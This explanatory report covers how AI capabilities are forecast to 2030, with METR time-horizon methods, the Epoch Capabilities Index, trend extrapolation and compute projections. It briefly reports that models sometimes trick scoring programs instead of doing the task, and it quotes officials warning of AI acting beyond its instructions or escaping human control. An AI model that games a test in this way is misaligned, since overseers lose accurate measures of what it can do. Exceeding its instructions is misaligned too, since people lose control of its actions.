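# Forecasting AI Capabilities to 2030: How Projections Are Made, How Well They Have Done, and How Far National Strategies Can Rely on Them

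## What is being forecast, and what "cautiously optimistic" means

AI capability forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do at a future date. Governments do it to plan, AI companies do it before committing money to data centres, and a small field of research groups and forecasting websites specialises in it. Most of the effort goes into forecasting frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date. The year 2030 has become a common horizon. It is near enough for present trends to be relevant and just far enough away for a government to pass a law or train some people first.

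Frontier AI in December 2026 consists largely of language models that work as agents, planning a task, writing and running code, looking things up and correcting mistakes over hours of work. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks this ability with the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability. For software tasks at 50% reliability, the horizon grew from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, according to *AI Scenarios 2030* (UK Government Office for Science, 2026), which cautions that the figure does not carry over to other kinds of work. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reported in November 2026 that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary forecasting questions. A METR estimate reported the same month put AI progress at Anthropic,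 a leading developer, at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

### Forecasts, scenarios and targets

A forecast is a statement about the future with a probability or range attached, so that people can score it against what happens. In February 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, gave a 25% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. AGI broadly means AI that matches or beats skilled people at most non-physical work, though Metaculus uses its own four-part test. If 2029 passes without AGI, that alone won't show that the 25% was wrong. But over many forecasts, anyone can check whether the things these forecasters call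 25% likely happen about a quarter of the time.

A scenario is a consistent account of one possible future, usually without a probability attached. The Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030, wrote that "they are not predictions", and put any estimate of their likelihood outside the scope of the work. Civil servants are meant to test a policy against each scenario to see where it would fail. Nothing that happens by 2030 can prove these scenarios wrong, but all five could fail to prepare people for something important.

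*AI 2027*, which a research group called the AI Futures Project published in 2025, falls in between. It is a detailed story of the near future with dates in it. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), one of the scenario's writers said that vague statements are more likely to come true, but that it is "valuable to game things out in detail" even when the particular story is unlikely. A story with ten independent steps, each 80% likely, has about an 11% chance of coming true in full. However, a story with dates can be checked against events, and the group has checked its own. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from August, it estimated that real progress was running at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

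Forecasts can also be conditional, and readers tend to overlook the condition. In Alexander's example, whether the Democrats will win the next election is an ordinary question, while how a Democratic win would change the odds of a stock market crash is a conditional one. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has given dates that assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies deliberately slowed down, those dates would no longer apply, but this wouldn't make the forecast wrong. Quoting the dates without the condition adds a political prediction that nobody will deliberately slow development, which the forecasters chose not to make.

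A forecast also depends on its target, the event or quantity being forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, collects several widely differing definitions of AGI. The one in OpenAI's founding charter is based on most economically valuable work. Another requires AI to match or exceed the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Under a third, which compares models with a well-educated adult across ten domains of cognition, GPT-4 scored 27% and the 2025 model GPT-5 scored 57%. The choice of target can affect a forecast more than anything the forecaster knows about AI. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116, 69 years later, for the "full automation of labor", which sounds like nearly the same thing.

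With that warning, current forecasts range from 2027 to 2047. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. This means, roughly, AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. The Metaculus median for AGI is 2033, and the researchers' forecast is 2047.

These dates span twenty years, but they are for different milestones. An AI that excels at AI research could exist well before one that outperforms people at everything, and Sarma and colleagues note that the Metaculus test sets a lower bar than many common definitions of AGI. The most distant date is also the oldest forecast, made before any of the progress that took the time horizon from minutes to hours. A similar survey one year earlier had given 2060. Forecasts can also move later, as the Metaculus dates did by about two years in the year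 to February 2026. Forecasters would still disagree if they used the same definitions. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

### Capability, use and effect

Even forecasts with precise targets can be about different things. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built the system, from when people have it in their everyday products and workflows, and from when it measurably changes productivity, labour markets or national security. These stages can be called capability, use and effect. Capability is what a model can do in a test, use depends on who adopts it and how far they trust it, and effect covers growth, jobs and harm. On this account, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts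 no major impact on labour until 2045 may both be right.

It is unclear how long the gaps last. In US manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Sarma and colleagues cite this delay, but they also cite ChatGPT reaching 100 million users within two months as a reason not to rely on the electricity example. This reason is weaker than it looks because the ChatGPT figure measures use, not the delay before an effect, and many people can try a product without changing national output.

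Forecasters have started to separate these things. When the Government Office for Science revised its scenarios in 2026, it moved job losses from "adoption" to their own heading so that users would not confuse how widely people use AI with how it affects their work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a panel that answers separate questions about METR's time horizon, the arrival of AGI and AI's impact on society by 2040.

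An AI capability can cause harm before it is widely used. A model that finds security holes in software needs only a few hostile users to do damage, long before ordinary firms have worked out what to do with it. For this reason, Sarma and colleagues would tie safety and security measures to capability, and let labour and education policy follow observed economic effects, since those areas allow more time to adjust.

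### An informal label

"Cautiously optimistic" is a convenient name for a central forecast of strong, steady progress to 2030, with no stall or runaway acceleration and with effects gradual enough to manage. Forecasters do not define it as a category. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026), for instance, sorts futures by whether progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and finds all four plausible.

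Officials do use the phrase, though not necessarily about AI. Mary Daly, who heads the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, was "cautiously optimistic" about the US economy in May 2026 remarks that also discussed AI at some length, according to investingLive's *I don't see mass unemployment or displacement from AI* (2026). The Bank of Canada takes a similar attitude to AI without using the phrase. It already builds "limited gains" from AI into its projections, its deputy governor Michelle Alexopoulos told reporters that month, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Those projections concern AI's economic effects and imply very little about what the bank expects models to be able to do.

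The British government offers the closest thing to an official middle position. In PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026), published on 1 October, the minister called for a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism". Eleven days later the same minister, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that the country must prepare for serious incidents in which AI systems "behave unexpectedly or act beyond their instructions". By 2 December Lynch (2026), in *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*, was reporting that the minister had suggested he was worried about the risk of human extinction, days after the Prime Minister told MPs of a warning that AI could advance beyond human control. These positions need not contradict each other, because a person can expect steady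 progress and still fear where it leads.

"Optimistic" can mean that progress will be fast or that its consequences will be good, and writers switch between the two meanings. In a March 2026 speech from the European Central Bank (ECB, 2026), the "most optimistic scenarios" are those in which AI transforms cognitive work, robots transform physical work, and computing power generates most of the value in the economy. By that measure, the AI Futures Project is among the most optimistic forecasters. Yet Lifland and colleagues conclude from the project's own dates that companies should urgently pause or slow frontier development. Similarly, among the Government Office for Science's scenarios, the one with the most capable AI, Take-Off, includes severe risks from systems that do not act as intended, while in Slow Burn, where progress slows, security measures contain most harms.

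"Cautious" has a similar problem. A cautious estimate of AI progress is a low one. A cautious plan allows for a high one.

### Four claims

Splitting the projection into parts makes it possible to test it, because each part can fail while others hold:

1. Capability keeps rising at about the recent pace to 2030.
2. Progress does not run away through AI improving AI.
3. Gains in tests turn into useful work, but gradually.
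4. Institutions have time to adapt.

The standard argument for the claim about pace is that trends have held so far. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, projects training runs of about 10^29 arithmetic operations by 2030, thousands of times more than GPT-4 required, on clusters costing over $100 billion. Its researchers considered the usual reasons to expect a slowdown, including shortages of data, electricity and money, and found none compelling enough to abandon the trend. It is harder to say what the recent pace is. In March 2025, the writer Benjamin Todd estimated what a "continuation of trend" would mean for AI by the end of 2026. Looking back in October 2026, Todd judged those numbers too slow in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Anyone who predicts that the trend will continue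 therefore needs to specify the measure and the years used to calculate the trend.

A runaway would mean that AI speeds up AI research, the resulting better AI speeds it up further, and several years' worth of progress fits into one. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, did not see this happening in May 2026. He told Axios (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026) that the industry had "soft self-improvement", meaning that coding agents make engineers much more productive. METR's later estimate for Anthropic suggests the effect is no longer small. The estimate also makes the first two claims harder to reconcile. If AI already supplies part of the recent pace, then a forecaster who extends that pace is assuming that AI will keep helping, and can only mean that the help will stay roughly level rather than compound.

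The claim about useful work could be wrong because the gains might hardly come or might come all at once. The gains will also differ by field. Epoch AI expects AI tools to eventually raise productivity within scientific tasks by 10–20%, and software engineering to have changed dramatically by 2030. But it expects few if any of the drugs on sale by 2030 to have benefited even from the AI tools of 2025, because laboratory work and clinical trials take years however capable the AI is.

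A forecaster could be right about how fast AI will progress and still be wrong about how people will fare. The Government Office for Science wrote two scenarios in which progress continues and AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most work, labour markets adapt and the economy booms. This is probably the closest published scenario to the cautiously optimistic projection. In Transformation Economy, businesses push people out of most tasks and much of the profit goes abroad.

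Whether institutions have time to prepare depends on how fast they act and how fast AI advances. Hassabis still broadly expects AGI around 2030, thinks 2029 is possible, and believes that society has only a few years left to prepare. Sarma and colleagues point out that, as of early 2026, some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expected AGI in one to four years. If AGI arrives that soon, much of the preparation Sarma and colleagues recommend would have to happen far faster than planned to be finished in time. On the institutional side, the British government announced in October 2026 that it would establish a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents, many months after agents that work for hours had appeared.

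The projection is right only if all four claims are true. As an illustration, if each claim had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all four are true would be 41%. The claims are not independent, because a runaway would leave institutions very little time and slow adoption would give them more. Links like these can raise the joint probability above 41%, but never above the probability of the least likely claim.

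## How AI capability is turned into a number that can be tracked

The claim that AI capability keeps rising at about its recent pace requires a measure of capability that can be tracked over time. No single benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI models, works for long enough, because it can't distinguish between models that are all too weak or all too strong for it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of both problems. OpenAI's first GPT and its successor GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was a much better model. The much later o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when models score too high for it to separate them, which often happens within months of its release.

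Two measures stay useful for longer. METR's time horizon expresses AI ability in hours of human work. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

### Timing people, then testing models

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon. To measure it, METR needs tasks, then people, then models. The suite it used for most of 2026 had 228 tasks, nearly all in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program could score every one. The shortest tasks take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours.

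METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks while being timed, with the same instructions as the models, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. This gives a single slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. If two people needed 2 hours and 8 hours, for example, the geometric mean is 4 hours and the ordinary average is 5. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the tasks have no valid human time, sometimes because too few people succeeded, and that METR uses a value supplied by an expert for these tasks.

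The people whom METR times know only as much about the task as a new hire or a freelancer would. Someone already familiar with the project would be faster, so the measured times probably overstate how long an expert needs, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

Next, each model attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, with tools for running code and a limit on how much it can write. Each attempt passes or fails. Staff look through suspicious passes for cases where the model tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work. The calculation doesn't include how long the model takes, and models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon therefore means that the model has an even chance of completing a task that would take a person two hours, not that it can work alone for two hours.

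METR then fits a curve for each model, relating the chance of success to the human time:

logit(p) = a − b·log₂(t)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task, and t is the time the task takes a person. The logit of p is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). It equals 0 at 50%, where the odds are even, and 1.386 at 80%, where the odds are four to one. A better model has a higher a. The slope, b, is how much the logit falls each time the task length doubles. The fitting procedure finds the a and b that make the observed passes and failures most probable, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which the fitted curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the value at which it crosses 80%.

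METR calculates the horizons without using release dates, then plots them against those dates. The straight line on its well-known chart, which has a logarithmic scale, is therefore a finding rather than an assumption.

A model's "even chance" on two-hour tasks is an average over tasks, some of which it completes much more reliably than others. On tasks that take people from 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5, which then had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. All of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. A model that fails a task near its horizon will therefore often fail again if it retries the same task.

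### Why the 50% and 80% figures are so far apart

The formula determines the ratio between the two published horizons. At 50%, the logit is 0, so log₂(t) = a/b. At 80%, it is 1.386, so log₂(t) = (a − 1.386)/b. The difference is 1.386/b doublings, so the 50% horizon is 2^(1.386/b) times the 80% horizon. A steeper curve has a larger b, which brings the two horizons closer together.

In May 2026 METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more at 50% reliability and at 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%. Taking the first figure as 16 hours, the ratio is about 5.2, or 2.4 doublings, which gives a slope of just under 0.6. On this curve the model would complete about 91% of one-hour tasks and 24% of 64-hour tasks. The two horizons are consistent despite the large gap between them, but this calculation does not show that the curve is right, because a curve with two adjustable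 numbers will always fit two points.

The slope can differ between models, so comparisons between them depend on the reliability level chosen. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 12 hours. Its 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, according to adjusted figures in a March 2026 note from METR, and this implies a slope of only 0.4. Mythos Preview's horizon was at least a third longer than Opus 4.6's at 50% reliability, but more than two and a half times as long at 80%.

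Neither 50% nor 80% success is close to what most employers would call reliable. If Mythos Preview's curve held at higher success rates, its 99% horizon would be about four minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a handful of broken tasks could ruin the result. It expects them to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons. If horizons double every four months, models whose curves have the same slope as Mythos Preview's would reach 80% reliability at any given task length nine or ten months after they reach 50%.

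### One scale for many benchmarks

The ECI has no human clock. It uses item-response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students who had sat different exams, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains. Ho and colleagues set out the basic equation, which in the notation used above is:

logit(score) = s·(C − D)

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is a slope that depends on how varied the benchmark's tasks are. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The equation has the same form as METR's, except that D replaces the human time. Nobody measures D directly, so the procedure estimates the capabilities and difficulties together from the scores alone.

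Suppose, for example, that model X scores 80% on benchmark A and 30% on benchmark B, while model Y has been tested only on B, where it scored 60%. With every slope set to 1, X's scores put B 2.2 units above A in difficulty, and the two scores on B put Y 1.25 units above X in capability. Y should therefore score about 93% on A. The real calculation covers all the models and benchmarks at once. Ho and colleagues took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, left out models with three benchmarks or fewer, and used a standard least-squares routine to find the values that best reproduced the scores.

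Only differences matter in the equation, so someone has to choose the scale's zero and unit. Epoch AI scales the public index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. The scale has no maximum. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

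Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year on the original scale, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. A gain of 0.55 units is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The rise over time was close to a straight line, and as with METR's chart, the method for estimating each model's score did not use dates.

A formula fitted to models with both a capability score and a METR time horizon converts a score of C into a horizon of exp(3.69 × C − 4.58) minutes. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (R² = 0.85). The formula gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4, which scores 1.60, and about 3 hours for GPT-5, which scores 2.65, both near METR's own figures. If capability rises by 0.55 units a year, the horizon doubles about every four months. This is not an independent measurement of the doubling time, because the conversion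 was fitted to METR's data. But the ECI also shows that ability rose steadily across a much wider set of tests, most of which had nothing to do with how long tasks take people.

The conversion is also easy to extend too far. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points roughly matched one doubling of the horizon, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, but that rule came from models with horizons of a few hours at most. Claude Fable 5.2 is 24 points above GPT-5, so the rule would make its horizon about 28 times longer, or between 60 and 100 hours depending on which of METR's figures for GPT-5 is used. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that such conversions give task lengths many times longer than those OpenAI and Google see in their own work.

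A single number simplifies capability, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. Claude models did better than the equation predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. A single scale will always fit labs that specialise poorly. The method is also weak at estimating the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. When almost every model scores near zero, the scores contain little information about how hard the test is, and Ho and colleagues suspect that their method makes such tests look harder than they are.

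Epoch AI rebuilt the index in 2026 as a Bayesian model, which starts with a range of plausible values for each capability and difficulty and narrows those ranges as scores come in. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that the change gives the uncertainty estimates a better justification and lets users compare two AI models directly. The earlier method gave only the size of a lead, while a Bayesian model can also give the probability that the leader is really ahead.

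The revised index is sensitive to how perfect scores are handled, as Tim H (2026) reported on 17 November in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. Under the equation, only a model of infinite capability would score exactly 100%, so anyone fitting it has to clip perfect scores to something slightly lower. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, clipping to 99% places the model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, while clipping to 99.9% places it 6.9 units above, which implies a much more capable model. The choice will matter more as benchmarks saturate and more perfect scores enter the data.

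### Running out of hard tasks

The same problem affected METR's measure sooner, because it depends on a single suite of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

The new tasks made the results more precise. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central estimate under the old suite and 2.3 times under the new one. The new tasks also made the trend steeper, because estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

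| Models released since | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figures in the top row agree partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. In the other two rows, the doubling time is about a fifth shorter under the new suite, in which more than half of the tasks were new or revised. METR concluded that the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. The starting year mattered more than the suite, because growth since 2024 was roughly twice as fast as growth since 2019 on either suite.

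The enlarged suite was useful for only a few months. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the benchmark was nearly saturated. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Fitting a curve requires failures as well as successes. If a model passes most of the longest tasks, the data barely constrain the task length at which its success rate drops below half, and the estimate could be almost any length beyond those tasks.

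Mythos Preview scored higher in May, when METR estimated its time horizon at "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR wrote "at least" because only five tasks in its suite took people 16 hours or more, so the model may have been a good deal better than the estimate. METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

The replacement task suite arrived on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's new evaluations of public models, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the new suite has tasks far longer than any in the old one and some that are more open-ended, including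 judgement-heavy work at which models still did worse than people. The exponential trend continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reported that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which falls between METR's January estimates of 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024. Testing on longer tasks therefore revealed neither a sharp acceleration nor a slowdown that the old suite's ceiling had hidden.

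### What happens when people redo the analysis

Because METR publishes its data, outsiders have redone its analysis with other assumptions. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, questioned METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes a human adds the same amount of difficulty for a model. They replaced the straight line this assumption produces with a flexible curve fitted to data from all 228 tasks and 26 models, and tested the approach on held-out tasks. Their versions predicted success better than the standard fit on all twelve of their measures.

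The curve was close to straight over most of its length but nearly flat for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, human time is almost no help in predicting whether a model will succeed. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and look identical on METR's chart. The new fit differs most from the old one for models of the GPT-4 era and hardly at all for the strongest models.

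Their method also gives each model an ability score that, like the ECI, does not depend on converting difficulty into minutes. After rescaling, these scores followed METR's published horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996, so METR's line appears to be a good record of how ability has grown. The minutes and hours on the axis are less reliable, and the conversion may not stay linear for tasks longer than a day. In some fields it may not work at all. When METR tried its method on tasks about understanding video, the time humans needed for a task had little to do with whether models could do it.

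METR's own doubts are about its highest estimates. Its March note followed the discovery that a penalty term had mistakenly made the fitted curves too shallow. Removing the term cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. The note also covered other choices that a reasonable analyst might have made.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on recent 50% horizons | Effect on recent 80% horizons |
|---|---|---|
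| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 either way | Not given separately |
| Shape of the curve | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
| Private tasks only | Mostly within 5–10%; Opus 4.6 40% lower | Mostly lower |
| Noise in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower (0–60%) | Perhaps 20% higher (0–50%) |

The effect of curve shape comes largely from easy tasks. Models occasionally fail a trivial task, which the standard curve treats as almost impossible, so the fitted curve becomes shallower to accommodate the failure. When METR replaced every Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes with a success, the curve became steeper. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved, while its 80% horizon almost doubled.

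Opus 4.6's lower horizon on private tasks shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. About 15% of the suite is public, so a model could have seen those tasks in training. Without them, Opus 4.6's horizon was 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from a few machine-learning research problems, including one that Opus 4.5 had never solved and Opus 4.6 solved every time. Anthropic said it had not trained on these problems, and METR found no sign of memorisation, so the gain probably reflected real skill at one kind of task. That skill had a large effect on the horizon because the suite had few long tasks of any other kind.

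The human times used to measure task length are noisy. METR found that four out of five individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and four out of five expert estimates within a factor of four. These errors inflate the scores of the best models, because the tasks that appear longest are disproportionately those whose length was overestimated, and the best models get credit for solving them. METR's rough correction lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25–40% under the standard curve, but made little difference for models before Opus 4.5.

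*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published on 29 November, tested how the same errors affect the doubling time. ErnestScribbler pointed out that METR had treated each human time as exactly known and ignored the people who tried and failed. If half the people who attempt a task fail, the task is harder than the times of the successful half suggest. Including the failures raised horizons by 28–47%, an effect about as large as METR's noise correction but in the opposite direction. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

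### How far to trust the slope and the level

The doubling time is much steadier than the horizons because only an error that affects new models differently from old ones can change it. If every human time in the suite were too long by a factor of 2.3, every model's horizon would be too long by the same factor. Correcting this would lower the whole line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope.

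METR's noise correction lowers the newest horizons and leaves the old ones alone, so it slows the measured growth rate, but only slightly. The horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which is 7.7 doublings, or one every 4.6 months. Cutting the final figure by 36%, METR's central correction for the standard curve, lengthens the doubling time only to 5.0 months, because it removes less than one of those doublings.

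The chart's slope could be further off if METR assigned its more skilled people to the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test. The long tasks would then be longer than they appear, so recent models would be more capable than the chart shows and growth would have been faster. METR would need to release more data to settle this.

On this evidence, the horizon on well-specified software tasks has been doubling every three to five months since 2023, and changing the statistical method hardly affects this rate. The horizon of any one model is less certain. The estimate of 16 hours for Mythos Preview could have been 9 or 50. A government should not write a law that takes effect when a model's measured horizon passes 40 hours, because two competent analysts could disagree about whether it had.

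An error in the measured time horizon shifts forecast dates by a fixed amount, while an error in the growth rate matters more the further ahead the forecast looks. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a measurement that is wrong by a factor of 2.3 shifts the date of any milestone by only a little over four months. But over two years, a doubling time of 131 days multiplies the horizon by about 48, and one of 89 days multiplies it by about 300. Both doubling times come from the same task suite and method, and differ only in whether the trend starts in 2023 or 2024.

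## How trends are extended to 2030

Forecasters use two methods to project AI capabilities to 2030. Some take a measure of what AI can do, such as the time horizon, and extend its past trend. Others project the inputs to AI (computing power, money, data, chips and electricity) and then estimate what models built with those resources could do. Extending a trend requires only a starting point and a growth rate. Projecting the inputs takes far more work, but it can reveal what might stop the growth.

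### Continuing the line

If the time horizon doubles at regular intervals, its value t months from now is

H(t) = H₀·2^(t/d)

where H₀ is the horizon today and d is the doubling time in months. The best public models had a horizon of about 5 hours in November 2025, and December 2030 comes 61 months later. METR's data have supported three doubling times at one point or another: 7 months for the early years of the trend, 4 months for the period since 2024, and 3.6 months in November 2026.

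| Doubling time | Doublings in 61 months | Horizon in December 2030 | Working years (2,000 hours each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 8.7 | about 2,100 hours | 1 |
| 4 months | 15.3 | about 195,000 hours | 97 |
| 3.6 months | 16.9 | about 630,000 hours | 315 |

The doubling time affects the result far more than any other input because it is in the exponent. Shortening it by a tenth, from 4 months to 3.6, more than triples the result, and shortening it from 7 months to 4 multiplies the result by more than 90. Doubling the starting horizon would only double every figure.

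The disagreement looks smaller when expressed in dates. Solving the formula for time gives t = d·log₂(H/H₀), where d is the doubling time, H the chosen horizon and H₀ the starting horizon. A horizon of one working year is 400 times the starting value, or 8.6 doublings. AI would reach it around the end of 2030 on the slowest trend, in autumn 2028 on the middle one and in mid-2028 on the fastest. Two forecasters whose figures for 2030 differ by a factor of three may therefore disagree by only three or four months about when AI will reach a given horizon, so dates are usually better for planning.

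One year into the five-year projection, the three lines give about 16, 40 and 50 hours for November 2026. METR's estimate for GPT-6 Astra that month was about a working week. The estimate came from a new set of tasks, so it is only roughly comparable with the earlier 5 hours, but it is hard to reconcile with a doubling time of 7 months.

The largest figures in the table don't have a clear meaning. The time horizon depends on how long a task takes one person, and 195,000 hours is about 97 working years, while a whole career is about 40 years, or 80,000 hours. Teams do complete projects of that size. A hundred engineers put in about that much work in a year, mostly on pieces that take days or weeks each. An AI system that could finish the pieces, plan how they fit together and catch the mistakes could deliver the whole project with a far shorter horizon, but a system that was bad at planning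 might fail even if it could do every piece. Beyond a few months of work, a longer horizon is less and less useful for predicting which projects AI could take on.

Ho and colleagues extended the scale behind the ECI in the same way. At 0.55 units a year, the best models would score about 4.4 by October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. Their formula, fitted to METR's data, converts a score of 4.4 to a time horizon of about 1,900 hours, close to the roughly 2,150 hours that the four-month line gives for the same month. Their own estimate is 17 weeks, which is close to the formula's result only if a week means all 168 hours. The 95% interval runs from 2.6 to 30 weeks, a more than elevenfold range for a forecast only three years ahead.

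### How much of the trend comes from computing power

An extended line gives no warning of a shortage, so it helps to know what has been pushing it up. Ho and colleagues compared models that a developer had built in the same way but at different sizes. Within such a family, capability rose with the logarithm of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training:

C = k·ln(F) + b

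Here F is training compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Across three families of Meta's Llama models, k averaged 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.30 units a year. If training compute grows 4.5-fold in a year, it adds 0.168 × ln(4.5), or about 0.25 units. The two contributions add up to the full 0.55 largely because b is whatever remains after subtracting the effect of compute.

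This split allows a rough estimate of the effect of a shortage. If training compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold, capability would rise by about 0.45 units a year, and the horizon would double about every 5 months instead of every 4. If training compute stopped growing, the horizon would double every 7 to 8 months, close to the slowest line in the table above.

Both estimates are uncertain. Three model families are a small sample, and algorithms could contribute anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year. The calculation also assumes that algorithms would keep improving without more compute, although researchers need compute to test ideas. A compute shortage could therefore slow progress more than estimated.

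### Epoch AI's projection of the inputs

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, the full version of the study that Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, extends the past growth of each input separately.

| Input | Growth per year | Projection for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, largest model | 4–5× | About 10^29 operations |
| Cost of training a frontier model | 2–3× | A cluster of chips costing about $200 billion |
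| Training data for language models | 2.7× | Public human text largely used up; more synthetic data, images and video |
| Installed AI chips | 2.3× | The equivalent of 600 million Nvidia H100s |
| Power for the largest training run | 2.1× | About 10 gigawatts |

Compute has grown faster than cost because a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much chip performance each year and because training runs have become longer. Epoch AI expects runs to stop lengthening, because a model that takes too long to train is out of date by the time it is finished. If runs stay the same length, spending growth of 2–3× a year and the 1.3× gain in performance per dollar would increase compute by 2.6–3.9× a year. To keep compute growing at 4–5× a year, developers would have to raise spending faster than in the past or get more compute from each dollar.

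Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the compute trend has held. In spring 2026, the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of was still that of Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Growth of 4.5× a year from Grok 4 would have produced a run about three times as large by spring 2026, and would produce one 200 times as large, at 10^29 operations, in early 2029. A run larger than Grok 4's may well have taken place, since developers often do not disclose these figures, though money, chips and power are easier to observe.

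### Money

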